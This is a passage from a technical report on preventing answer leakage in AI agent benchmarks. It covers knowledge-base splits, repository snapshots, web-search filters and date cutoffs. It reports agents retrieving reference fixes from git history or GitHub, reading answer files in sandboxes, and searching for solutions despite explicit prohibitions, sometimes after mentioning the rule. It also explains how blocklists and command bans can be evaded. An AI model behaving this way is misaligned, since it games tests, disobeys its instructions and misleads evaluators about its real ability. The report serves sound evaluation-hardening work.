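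The team wanted agents to have the same information as human entrants, who read the forum and build on each other's notebooks. They designed an agent, CoMind, for this setting. It starts with the highest-scoring notebooks and the most popular discussions, like someone who joins near the end of a competition, after hundreds of others have shared what works.

A score on MLE-Live therefore estimates how well an agent would do as one more entrant in a busy competition, but it is a poor guide to how the agent would handle a new task. A company that wants to forecast its own sales has no forum where a thousand people have worked on the same data. MLE-InsightBench is much closer to that situation because it offers experience from similar problems but none from the problem itself.

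Models that entrants shared before a competition's deadline could still leak answers. MLE-bench takes its test sets from Kaggle's public training data, so a model trained on all of that data has already learned from the test examples. Li and colleagues therefore restricted CoMind's access to public datasets and let it view only other entrants' code. An evaluator who turns old competitions into a benchmark should also restrict access to shared models and datasets, whatever their date.

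CoMind, using OpenAI's o4-mini, earned medals in 36% of the 75 competitions. Neo, the best of the systems it was compared with, earned medals in 34.22%, but Li and colleagues took that figure from the MLE-bench leaderboard, so Neo had run without access to their collection.

A smaller experiment on 20 of the easier competitions gives a better idea of how much access to the target's own discussions affects scores. All agents used the same model, and each score is the average share of human entrants the agent beat. The earlier agent AIDE scored 0.512 alone, 0.510 when it could retrieve popular discussions and notebooks, and 0.469 when it received a top-voted notebook for each draft. CoMind scored 0.668 and did worse without the shared material.

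The effect of retrieval on AIDE varied widely by task type, which the average doesn't show. With retrieval, its score rose from 0.483 to 0.688 on tasks with tabular data but fell from 0.61 to 0.338 on text classification. The agents had only five hours and four processors, so AIDE may have copied ambitious methods that it couldn't finish. The knowledge base was full of material about the targets yet failed to raise the average score, so an evaluator can't conclude from a lack of improvement that a knowledge base is clean.

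Li and colleagues also entered CoMind in eight competitions that were still running. This is the safest form of the date rule, since nobody could have written up the winning solution yet. CoMind finished in the top 7.35% on average and beat the best public notebook in five of the eight. In the other three, submitting that notebook would have done at least as well. Results from this kind of test should include the best public notebook's score, because the difference is what the agent contributed.

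### Building a split

An evaluator can apply the same ideas to any knowledge base. The order of the steps matters because a forbidden source is much easier to remove before a model blends it into a summary.

1. **List the targets and choose the rule.** For each target, write down its opening date and deadline, its other titles and editions, and any known solutions. If the result is meant to show performance on new tasks, exclude the target's own material and everything the target could have influenced.
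2. **Record where every item came from.** This provenance record should include the address, author, source task, date of publication, date of the last edit, and anything the item reuses. For the Prize 2 notebook, the entry "reuses code from the winner of Prize 1" would be enough to exclude it when Prize 1 is the target. Leave a field blank rather than guess, and treat an item of unknown origin as forbidden.
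3. **Remove forbidden items, then extract the advice.** Link each piece of advice to the passages behind it. In MLE-InsightBench, the submission system also rejected advice until the agent had read every required source in full.
4. **Freeze the collection.** Stop adding to it before the first scored run, and compute a hash of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, so a later change to the file will show up as a different code.
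5. **Search for the targets.** Start with names and abbreviations, then search for column names from the data, which often survive in code after the competition's name has gone. For example, a notebook that uses columns called "rule_violation" and "positive_example_1" almost certainly comes from a competition about Reddit comments, one of the 12 targets. Then look for near-duplicates of known solutions, by comparing both runs of identical words and embeddings, which can reveal a paraphrase. To test the search, hide a few winning write-ups in a spare copy of the collection, some of them reworded, and see whether it finds them.
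6. **Have a second person check the decisions.** They should work from the provenance records without knowing how the agent scored. MLE-InsightBench has 148 sources and 12 targets, which makes 1,776 pairs, and most would take only a few seconds to judge.
7. **Publish a manifest.** This is a list of every item in the collection, with its provenance, its hash and the reason for admitting it. Add the items removed and why. If copyright prevents sharing the text, publish the addresses and hashes. The *mle bench* leaderboard had a column for leaked test labels but none for knowledge sources, so without a manifest its readers couldn't compare entries on this point.

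For a collection too large to read, the second person can check a random sample, but a clean sample does not rule out leaks. If n randomly chosen items contain no leak, the 95% upper limit on the share of leaking items is about 3/n. After 300 clean items, up to 1% of the collection could still leak. In a collection the size of MLE-Live's notebooks, 1% is about 157 notebooks, and one could be enough to reveal a task's solution. It is better to read the items most similar to each target first and use the random sample as an extra check.

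Lessons from an agent's own earlier runs also need to be kept separate from test tasks. In *SkillRevise* (2026), which describes a system that revises stored skills, an agent repairing a repository may use file names and tests from the current task, but a stored recipe for patching that particular repository counts as leakage. Skills must tell the agent how to find a path or value instead of recording it. A manual audit of the stored skills found no leaked answers, but the paper notes that the audit can't prove every discarded draft was free of them.

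Recording where knowledge came from doesn't by itself separate it from the test tasks. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes Zep Agent Skills, a system that turns successful agent runs into skills that cite their evidence. The skills raised pass rates by 4.5 to 18.8 points on three benchmarks, and the gain was largest on tasks that the agent supplying the runs had already solved. The paper leaves open whether the skills transfer to new tasks. Its result is useful to a company whose agents repeat similar work, but it isn't an estimate of performance on unfamiliar tasks.

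### What strict exclusion costs

The most relevant expertise for a task usually comes from the tasks most similar to it, which are also the sources most likely to leak. If Prize 2 is the test task, excluding the whole series removes Numina's code, data and model, which were the natural starting point for a human entrant. The score would then underestimate what an agent could do in a real follow-up competition.

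Results from MLE-InsightBench suggest that this loss could be substantial. When agents with DeepSeek-V4-Flash opened a skill, they mostly chose the account of the most similar source competition, such as Image Matching 2024 for Image Matching 2025. Competition accounts alone raised the normalised score on Image Matching 2025 by 430.5%, against 174.2% for the domain summary alone. On March Mania 2025, another target with earlier editions among its sources, the gains were 110.7% and 79.8%. The domain summaries also draw on those earlier editions, so the comparison doesn't show how much an agent would lose without them. But the energy task had no earlier edition and still improved greatly, so a strict rule needn't remove most of the benefit.

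Whether an agent should have access to earlier editions of a contest depends on the claim the evaluator wants to support. An evaluator measuring performance on a contest that returns every year should allow them. If the claim is about unfamiliar problems, it is better to exclude the whole series, even when the test tasks had no influence on the source material.

Evaluators who want to support both claims can test the agent with both versions of the knowledge base and report the difference in results, which estimates the value of the related editions. The extra cost is moderate. Jin and colleagues spent $903 extracting all their advice, including $565 for the accounts of individual competitions. To remove a series, evaluators can delete its accounts and keep the rest, so they would only need to rebuild the domain summaries and general entries, for at most about $340 at the same prices. Running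 the agent again six times on each of the 12 tasks would add about $135 in model fees and 15 days of computing on one GPU.

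## Code repositories that contain the answer

People who build coding benchmarks have less choice about what to include than people who build knowledge bases, because the agent has to work inside a project whose maintainers have already fixed the bug. The fix is usually on the project's public page and may also be in the agent's local copy.

### How a fixed bug becomes a test

Tasks in SWE-bench and its successors come from pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review and then merge into the code. According to Epoch AI, SWE-bench uses merged pull requests that resolved issues and also changed the project's tests. The agent is given the code as it stood before the merge, and the pull request supplies the hidden tests and the reference fix, often called the gold patch.

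Builders then check that the task works. The CodeArts Model Team (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, describes a pipeline in which the unmodified code must run, the new tests must expose the defect, and the original fix must make them pass.

### Where the fix remains within reach

**Later commits.** Git keeps a project's history in a folder called .git. The command "git reset --hard" returns the working files and the current branch to an earlier commit, but it doesn't delete the commits that came after. Other branches, tags or saved references may still point to them, and "git log --all" will then list them. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the original SWE-agent setup for SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, ran only this reset. *Claw-SWE-Bench* attributes its own leak to image-building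 code that removed later commits for Python projects but, for other languages, removed only the link to the online repository and left the local history intact.

An agent with internet access can open the original pull request. Jain shows Opus 4.8 asking GitHub which files a pull request had changed, and GitHub's response also included the changes themselves. The benchmark's own repository can also contain the answers. Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, has public reference solutions. *K2-Horizon* (2026) audited 500 passing runs by one model and found four in which the model had downloaded the solution and tests from the benchmark's repository.

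**A newer release.** If the test environment includes a version of the software released after the fix, the agent may be able to read the repaired code or at least learn that a repair exists. In a task about jq, a program for processing data files, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug with the installed copy of jq. The bug didn't appear because that copy was newer than the fix. Jain reports that the agent inferred that somebody had already solved the issue and went looking for the solution.

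Bug reports often link to the code they describe. OpenAI gives an example from the Python library scikit-learn, where the issue text includes a GitHub link to the line in question. The link points to a specific old version, so the page doesn't show the fix, but it takes the agent to the site that also hosts the fix. Issue and pull request numbers can also lead the agent to the fix, since commit messages often repeat them.

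Evaluators sometimes leave the answer in the environment. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports 103 tasks in which GLM-5.2 opened answer files inside its sandbox. The K2-Horizon audit flagged 24 passes, and in eight of them the agent had read the expected answer from the task's setup scripts.

### The 2025 report on future commits

In 2025, researchers at Meta reported on GitHub that agents taking SWE-bench Verified could look at the future state of a repository. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 was repairing version 5.2.4 of the testing tool pytest when it found that the bug was already fixed in later versions and decided to apply the same fix.

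SWE-bench's maintainers called this an ordinary bug. They had written code to hide later history and believed it was sufficient. They said that only recent models had begun to exploit the gap, and only in a tiny fraction of runs. But that estimate came from a quick preliminary search, and the existing trajectories could not be checked automatically, so the number of affected runs remains unknown.

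The maintainers removed later history from the benchmark's environment images (the packaged file systems in which agents work) and did more cleanup in early 2026. This didn't fix copies that evaluators had already downloaded, and Jain's team, for example, was still using images from before the fix. Evaluators who report a run on SWE-bench Verified should therefore also state which version of the images they used.

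In November 2025, a member of the team published a different check, which compared the submitted patches with the reference fixes. The script ignored comments and files that the reference fix didn't touch, then looked for every changed block of the reference fix in the submitted patch. SWE-bench (2025) reports that, on average, 6.7% of the patches in a SWE-bench Verified submission matched exactly, and that only one submission exceeded 13%. That submission, from an agent called Honeycomb, had a match rate of 78.7%, but its file held 2,236 predictions instead of 500, and the extra ones were probably reference solutions included by mistake. On the 500 that counted, the rate was 3.2%.

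These figures suggest that agents aren't copying wholesale, but they provide little evidence about occasional leaks. The team planned to question submissions with a match rate above 20%, but an agent that normally matched 6.7% of the fixes and copied another 10% outright would reach only about 17%, and reworded copies wouldn't count as matches. Exact matches can also occur without copying. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 repairing a bug in the astronomy library Astropy whose reference fix replaces a single line, and one of the model's edits was identical to the reference.

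### How far scores fall when the repository is sealed

Jain compared Cursor's usual harness with a strict one, which replaced the project's history with a single commit and blocked internet access except to package registries, from which developers install software. The table gives some of the results. "Max" and "xhigh" are settings for how much a model reasons.

| Benchmark | Model | Usual harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
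|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

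On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth of 18 model settings to last. Cursor makes Composer, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate the drop.

A language model also audited the 731 trajectories of Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and found that the agent had looked up the fix on the public web in 57% of them and had taken it from the local history in 9%. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix. Those runs account for about 55 of the 87.1 points, but the score fell by only 14.1 points in the strict harness, so Opus could evidently solve most of those tasks without the fix.

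Removing later commits can lower scores even when web access is unrestricted. *Claw-SWE-Bench* tested eight models on 300 tasks before and after this cleanup, and none scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. A drop of 2 points could easily be chance, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce no increase in eight comparisons. In Jain's experiment, Opus 4.7 lost between 1.6 and 5.1 points on the same benchmark, depending on the reasoning setting, although the strict harness also restricted the web. The amount of leakage clearly depends on more than the model. Jain notes that attempts to find the fix became more common when the prompt told the agent not to stop working.

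*GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of video game programming, ran five agent configurations with and without network access on tasks taken from existing repositories. With access, four of them retrieved the original source code, and those four solved more tasks than they did without it.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) allowed web access in its SWE-bench runs, but a manual check found no agents that looked up the pull request. Web access made up less than 1% of tool calls. One of the models was Sonnet 4.5, which is older than the models with the largest drops in Jain's table, so the finding is weak evidence about current agents.

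### What the controls cost

The simplest control is to delete the history and start a new repository with one commit. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) does this by default, but it also describes a test that kept the full history of bluemonday, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The agent searched the history for an issue number mentioned in the bug description and found a commit with the same change that the current bug needed. It followed that commit almost line by line, describing it as the fix pattern "used before".

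The paper treats this as leakage, and warns that even a commit older than the bug may contain the answer when an old fault returns. That seems too strict if the score is meant to show how well an agent maintains real software. A maintainer with a new bug can read every earlier commit, and looking up how colleagues fixed a similar fault is good practice. On a new task, only commits made after the starting point are unavailable. A single-commit repository is easier to get right, but it also removes the earlier fixes that an agent could legitimately use.

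Some tests need the repository's history. *SWE-Time* (2026) includes tasks in which the agent has to trace a fault to the commit that introduced it. It gives each task a separate repository with the history up to a cutoff date, and hides the developers' own findings about which commit caused the fault. The coding company Superconductor also keeps earlier history, but its cleanup removes every remote and every reference except the current branch, clears git's reflog, and deletes any commits that nothing points to.

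Other evaluators leave the history in place and forbid the agent to read it. In April 2026, the CodeArts Model Team described a policy that disallows "git log" and "git show". Where an agent's settings can't disable these commands, the team searches the run's log afterward and marks an otherwise successful run as failed if either appears. This takes little work and needs no new images. But "git log" is a routine command, so an agent that only looked at last week's commits would fail too. The rule also doesn't cover other ways to get at the history, such as "git cherry-pick", which copies a commit's changes into the working files.

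*MemDev-Bench* (2026) limits agents' Git commands to "git status" and some forms of "git diff". It also forbids them from reading the target project in installed packages, download caches or any other copy on the machine, though they may inspect other libraries. These are instructions, so somebody still has to check that agents followed them. Where the task permits it, deleting the commits that contain the answer is safer because agents then can't read them.

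The CodeArts policy also forbids fetching web pages. The team acknowledges that some issues contain links or images the agent needs to understand the problem, but considers leakage the greater risk. An evaluator can avoid most of this loss of context by saving the linked material as it existed when someone reported the bug, making sure it doesn't reveal the fix, and placing it in the task folder.

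Partial blocks keep more of the web available but leave gaps. The Center for AI Safety blocks five GitHub addresses by editing the hosts file. An agent could still find the fix on a mirror site, and one with administrator rights could undo the edit. The original history also stays inside the container under a hidden path until grading, where an agent might find it by searching the disk thoroughly. The Center cautions that its fixes may not be comprehensive. Jain's strict harness blocks far more but still allows package registries, which often carry later releases of the project under repair. For a Python library, the agent might only need to download the next version and compare the two. Jain calls the restriction a "best-effort control", and it would be stronger if it also blocked the target package and any release dated after the starting commit.

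### Leak checks in Agent Retrieval Bench

Removing the fix from the repository doesn't help if the question itself reveals the answer. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) tests whether an agent can find the files it needs to read before changing any code. The benchmark has 427 tasks from 25 repositories, each with a frozen copy of the code from before the fix. In one type of task, the agent sees the output of a failing test and has to find the source file responsible.

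Because the queries come from real pull requests, reviews and failures, Qin and Xie had to remove details that would reduce the task to matching text. They checked for four kinds:

- the exact path of a file that the agent is supposed to find
- the patch itself, or any raw list of changes
- the identifying code, or hash, of the commit that fixed the problem
- suggestions or review analyses that a model had generated

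All four checks found zero cases in the released benchmark. Qin and Xie rightly claim only that they excluded these direct leaks. They classify 96 of 287 tasks as having queries whose words point fairly directly to the target file's path or contents. Many of these clues are legitimate, since a developer would have them too, but a check for exact paths can't separate those from the rest. The checks also don't address what a model remembers from training on these public repositories.

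Cleaning can make a task harder than the work it represents, because it removes the name of the relevant test file, which a real pull request may include. Qin and Xie limit this problem by keeping the file names that appear in error messages, because anyone debugging the failure would see them.

### Prohibited repositories in PaperBench

Research replication has the same problem on a larger scale, because a paper's published code can be the whole answer. In PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, agents must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch. They may use the web, but each paper has a list of prohibited sources that includes its authors' repository.

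The list is enforced mainly after a run ends. A program searches the agent's logs for the prohibited addresses, then people review the matches and disqualify runs that used the material. The agent can therefore still use the rest of the web, and a run isn't disqualified for a harmless mention, such as a prohibited link that appears in search results but the agent never opens.

A list of addresses can cover only the copies its makers know about. Someone may independently reimplement the method, before or after the list is finished. A copy of the official repository under another account has a different address, and a popular method may become a function in a general library that the agent installs by name. A search for the original address would miss all of these. They all count as leakage under the rule that leakage is whatever a genuinely new task would lack, because nobody has yet reimplemented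 a newly published paper.

Evaluators can narrow the gap by searching for the paper's title, the method's name and distinctive function names shortly before the runs, and comparing submitted code with every implementation they find. Papers often omit settings that appear only in the code, so an agent that obeys the prohibition may fail to reproduce a result for reasons that have little to do with its ability.

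### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified would still have two serious faults even if agents could not find the answers in its repositories. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to do the same.

One fault is in the tests. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Some tests require details that the issue never mentions. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import the function "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

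Leakage helps agents more when the tests are flawed. If a test requires a name that the issue doesn't give, an agent has to guess it unless it has seen the original fix. Some of the drop in scores after a repository is sealed may therefore come from tasks that no agent could reasonably pass without seeing the fix. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible without it, the maximum score without leakage would be about 84%.

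The other fault is training contamination, which cleaning the repository does not remove. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models about each task for up to 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 produced the reference fix for a bug in the web framework Django. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another Django fix from little more than the task's identifier.

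OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. Hanks reports in *SWE-bench Pro* that OpenAI later audited the public tasks and withdrew the recommendation. The large drops that Jain measured on SWE-bench Pro show that it also needs a sealed environment. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still covers the older benchmark but labels it "Flawed". Cursor prefers tests built from private repositories, which avoid most public copies of the answer, although outsiders can't inspect the tasks.

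### Preparing a repository snapshot

1. **Decide whether earlier history belongs to the task.** If it doesn't, delete the .git folder and create a new repository with one commit. If it does, copy only the starting commit and its ancestors into an empty repository. This is safer than copying everything and trying to delete the rest.
2. **Try to retrieve the fix.** Ask git for the fixing commit by its hash, and confirm that the request fails. List every branch, tag, stash and remote link. Do this for every task, since a cleanup script may work for one programming language and fail for another.
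3. **Keep the answers elsewhere.** Store the original history, hidden tests and reference patch outside the agent's environment, and bring them in only after the agent has finished.
4. **Search the whole disk.** Look for distinctive lines from the fix and the hidden tests, including in installed packages, caches, setup scripts and build files. Check that no installed program is a later release of the project under repair.
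5. **Read the issue as the agent will see it.** Remove links to the fix, pull request numbers that identify it, and comments written after the starting commit. Save legitimate linked material as local files.
6. **Close the network by default.** Install dependencies beforehand. If the agent must install more, use a registry copy that refuses the target project and anything released after the starting commit.
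7. **Check that the task still works.** Some projects read their version number from git tags and won't build without them. Run the hidden tests on the cleaned snapshot, first without the reference fix and then with it.
8. **Attack it.** Tell a capable agent to find the original fix by any available means, and repair whatever gap it uses. Repeat this until it fails, then record the image's hash and use that exact image for every scored run.

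## Restricting live web search during the test

An evaluator can search an entire repository snapshot for the fix, but the open web is too large for that and changes every day. If an agent needs web access, the evaluator has to control individual requests instead, and can do so at several points. The agent reads its instructions, writes a query, receives a list of results with snippets, and opens some of the pages. The harness can check the query, the results and the pages, compare the dates of results and pages with a cutoff, and hold a page back until a person approves it. The early checks take little computation but have little text to examine, since a query filter receives only the agent's own words, while a page filter receives the full text of the page.

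### Instructions to the agent

An instruction works only if the agent obeys it, but it removes no pages and can make distinctions that are hard to program. For example, it can allow an agent to research a type of software flaw but not to look up a walkthrough for the challenge it is attempting.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models web access and 23 medium-difficulty hacking challenges from Cybench. They tested three prompts. The first had no rule about looking for answers. The second told agents to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the flag or solution. The third and strictest listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure, even with the correct flag. The team audited every run and counted the same actions as violations under all three prompts, even though the first prompt did not forbid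 them.

| Instruction | Runs with a violation | All passes | Passes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Brief prohibition | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Detailed prohibition with a penalty | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

The middle row covers 21 models, because one model ended most of its runs without attempting the tasks.

The 15-point gap in the first row is an upper limit on the inflation. Models could evidently have solved some of those challenges without a violation, since the share of legitimate passes rose to 34.4% under the strictest prompt. Comparing that share with the original 41.5% suggests that about 7 points depended on violations. This estimate is rough because each model attempted each task only once per prompt.

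A stern, detailed prohibition may also discourage agents from doing legitimate research. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8 challenges legitimately with no instruction, 20 with the brief prohibition and 14 with the detailed one. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance can shift a model's result by about four challenges. The drop from 20 to 14 is larger, but among 22 models, one drop of that size could still occur by chance.

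Even under the strictest prompt, eight models produced 11 passes that involved violations. Runs in which agents searched the web for solutions fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which they looked for the answer in the test's own environment rose from 15 to 20. In seven cases, the model mentioned the rule and then broke it. Opus 4.8's violation rate fell from 65% of runs to zero, while Qwen3 Coder Next's stayed at 17% under every prompt. Evaluators can't assume that wording that worked on one model will work on another.

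These rates are far above the 0.3% of logs in which CAISI had found cheating on Cybench. This is partly because Kouremetis and colleagues included failed attempts and counted any search that named the challenge or its competition, whether or not it found a solution.

Agents doing medical research have also ignored instructions not to look up the answer. SciConBench, introduced in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), asks agents to reach the conclusions of systematic reviews, which are studies that combine the published evidence on a question. Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) report in *BioStudyBench* that SciConBench's creators found agents retrieved the published conclusion "even when instructed not to". SciConBench therefore comes with a harness that controls web access. It filters search results by the review's publication date and blocks the review's own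 content.

### A date limit only in the prompt

One experiment seems to show that date limits make no difference. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) built 200 research tasks from academic papers for *ADRA-Bank*. They were concerned that agents might find later papers that cite the source paper, so they added a publication-date limit to the prompt. Retrieval accuracy was 25.18% without the limit and 25.27% with it, and they concluded that such leakage had a negligible effect.

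The result is weak evidence, mainly because the agents were only asked to follow the date limit. If they ignored it and searched as before, the score would also have stayed the same.

Retrieval accuracy is also a poor measure of this kind of leak. In half of the scoring, the only correct source is the paper the annotators used to write the question, which the scoring program matches by its DOI, a permanent identifier for publications. An agent gets credit for this paper however it finds it, and a date limit aimed at later papers does not block it. In the other half, the agent has to find the works cited in review papers. Four agents scored only 0.25% to 4% on that half, even with a research plan written by experts, so the date limit could hardly lower their scores.

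A better test would use the search tool to filter out later papers, confirm from the logs that none got through, and compare the accuracy of the final reports. A later paper that summarises the source's findings would be more likely to affect what the reports say than which sources are retrieved.

There is separate evidence that models handle dates badly. *ExAnte* (2025) tested what models recall from training when told to respect a cutoff date. The models broke the cutoff most often for events within about a week of it. The experiment involved memory, not search, but an agent that must judge for itself whether a page is too recent faces a similar problem.

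### Filtering queries and results

Pang and colleagues use a harness that blocks queries containing words that identify a benchmark, so an agent that has guessed which test it is taking cannot look the test up by name. This filter would probably not have stopped the agent with the question about the probation officer, because that agent searched for phrases from the question. A rule against repeating the question's wording would block a lot of ordinary research, since an agent has to start from the words it is given.

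Name filters can also block unrelated searches. GAIA, a benchmark Pang and colleagues used to test their agent, shares its name with a European space telescope. A filter on that word would hinder an agent answering any question about the telescope's star catalogue. Requiring a second word, such as "benchmark" or "dataset", would avoid most of these errors but would allow searches for the name alone.

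Pang and colleagues apply the same rules to the search results, blocking Hugging Face's dataset pages, GitHub repositories, other known sources of leaks, and addresses that contain a benchmark's name. The harness has to filter the results before the model receives them, because a snippet alone can contain the answer, as it did in the probation-officer case. The tool that opens pages applies the rules again, in case an agent generates a blocked address itself or finds one on another page.

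The leaks in their audit show which cases such rules can handle. The table compares a rule that checks only the web address with one that checks the retrieved text against the test question.

| Where the agent found the answer | Address rule | Text comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset record in a search snippet | Works if the host is on the list | Works if it includes snippets |
| Benchmark files on Hugging Face | Works | Works |
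| Earlier solvers' logs on Hugging Face or GitHub | Works | Works if the logs repeat the question |
| GitHub issue correcting an answer | Works | May fail, since an issue needn't quote the question |
| Research paper that prints test questions | Usually fails | Works |

Papers about evaluations are the hardest pages to block by address. The paper in the audit that contained a test question, its answer and earlier attempts was on a preprint server, and nothing in its address indicated a benchmark. An evaluator could block the whole server, but the agent would then lose access to much of the recent literature in mathematics, physics and computer science.

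Address rules already remove a lot of useful material. GitHub hosts software documentation, public data and technical discussions as well as benchmark files. Blocking the site hardly matters for a question about a historical figure, but it might remove the best source for a question about a programming library. An evaluator can exempt particular repositories after checking them, although a repository can change after the check.

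Pang and colleagues say that their safeguards "virtually eliminate" leakage. Their results table gives lower scores with the safeguards on, but no leakage rate for those runs. The claim would be more convincing if they had audited the protected runs the same way as the unprotected ones.

### Checking the pages an agent opens

A page filter can compare a page's whole text with the question. After a run, Pang and colleagues search for suspicious addresses and queries, then use a language model to judge whether the retrieved content closely matches the question. An evaluator could run the model check during the test and withhold any page that matches. This would catch the evaluation paper and unknown copies of the benchmark, but it would require an extra model call for each page.

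Text comparison can miss translations, images of text, and pages that discuss the solution without quoting the question. It can also block legitimate sources. A question based on a news report will resemble that report, which the agent is supposed to find on a search benchmark. The filter therefore needs to distinguish a copy of the test question from a page that covers the same facts.

Another approach is to block particular documents wherever they appear. In *RMA*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a system of agents that develops mathematical proofs. In one experiment, they used 30 solved problems from published papers. They discarded any search result that led to the paper posing the problem or to any paper listed as evidence of its solution. The rule covered every preprint version, publisher page, index entry and mirror, as well as any result that quoted the problem.

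Blocking specific documents works well when the evaluator can list all the documents that contain the answer. It fails if other authors have published the same proof in a paper that isn't on the list. It may also remove definitions and background in the original paper that a mathematician would want to read.

These filters have to cover every tool that can reach the internet, because a filter on the search tool does not restrict a code interpreter with its own connection. The simplest protection is an allowlist of the only sites such tools may contact.

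Blocklists also need updating. Anthropic had to expand its list before rerunning the 11 BrowseComp questions flagged for Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026, a better check had found three more cases on Humanity's Last Exam, which lowered the score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. These corrections were small, but Anthropic already had a blocklist and a system for detecting cheating. It published its blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam in an appendix, so other evaluators can reuse it or look for gaps.

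### Canary strings, gates and encryption

Benchmark builders can support these filters by putting a canary string in their data files, so that a filter can reject any page containing it. This check is quick and almost never blocks a legitimate page. But the string usually marks the file as a whole, so someone who copies a single question into a paper or a log will probably leave it out.

Encryption protects a dataset better than gating, because an ordinary search for the question's words won't match an encrypted file. But neither helps once someone with legitimate access posts a readable copy. In the audit by Pang and colleagues, agents opened BrowseComp records on Hugging Face that showed the answer in plain text under three different labels.

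Encryption may also fail to protect the original. Anthropic's March 2026 report on BrowseComp describes Claude Opus 4.6 recognising the test and obtaining answers. Encryption still prevents accidental leaks, such as a search engine showing the answer in a snippet, but evaluators shouldn't count on it to stop a capable agent looking for the answers.

These protections don't cover traces of earlier runs, such as the shopping pages in Anthropic's report. A filter could check whether a page's address closely matches the test question. Blocking sites that publish visitors' queries would also stop the current run from leaving more traces for the next one.

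### Date cutoffs on the open web

Limiting search to pages from before the benchmark's release seems to avoid the need to list every leak, but it also excludes legitimate newer material. That loss matters a great deal for a question about current medical practice, though hardly at all for one about the eighteenth century. The cutoff also leaves older solutions searchable, so it offers no protection when the questions come from exams or competitions that were already online.

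Search engines also enforce dates badly. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 forecasting questions about past events. A forecaster was supposed to see only pages from before each question opened. The team collected about 100 pages per question and used a language model to check them for later information.

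Google returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff for 71% of the questions, and a page that revealed the answer for 41%. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. The language model agreed exactly with human reviewers on 76% of a test set, and most disagreements were by one severity level. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the filters clearly failed often.

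El Lahib and colleagues describe four causes:

- **Updated pages.** A database of missile launches first appeared in 2017 and passed a cutoff in 2021, but by then its maintainers had added launches up to 2023.
- **Related content.** An article from 2016 contained nothing recent, but a list of links beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page gave 2020 as the date of its last update, yet mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
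- **Missing events.** A timeline of US–Iranian conflict ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested that none had happened by 2024.

Checking the date printed on the page would not solve the first three problems, and in the third it would seem to confirm the error. Later information was more common with older cutoffs because the pages had had more time to change. It appeared in about 46% of pages for the 2021 and 2022 questions, compared with about 27% for the 2025 questions.

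The team also measured how much leaked pages helped a forecasting model, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. On 93 questions from 2025, the model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages containing major leaks. Leaks would probably help less in an ordinary search, because the experiment used only questions for which a page had revealed the answer and gave the model the leaked pages on their own.

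These leakage rates don't apply directly to a test such as Humanity's Last Exam, because ordinary news reports reveal the outcome of a forecasting question, whereas only a few pages reveal the answer to a question written for an exam. But the causes of the leakage apply to any date filter.

Stricter filtering helps but leaves some leaks. *OracleProto* (2026), another forecasting benchmark, uses a filter that also removes speculation about the period after the cutoff. An audit of 10,000 results that had passed the filter found facts from after the cutoff in 137 (1.37%). If leaks occurred independently at this rate, an agent that received 50 results would have about a 50% chance of encountering at least one.

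### BioStudyBench's restricted literature search

BioStudyBench, released in October 2026, has the most complete set of controls among these studies. In each of its 25 tasks, an agent must reach the findings of a published biomedical study by analysing public data. These biomedical studies first appeared between July and September 2026, after the reported training cutoffs of all eight models tested. The agents still need to read earlier research, because it explains what the variables mean and how researchers usually analyse them.

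In one task, the agent has to find out whether people with less magnesium in their blood are more likely to be depressed. It uses NHANES, a large health survey of the US population. The published study that supplied the question, known as the seed paper, found no clear association. An agent's literature search passes through these controls:

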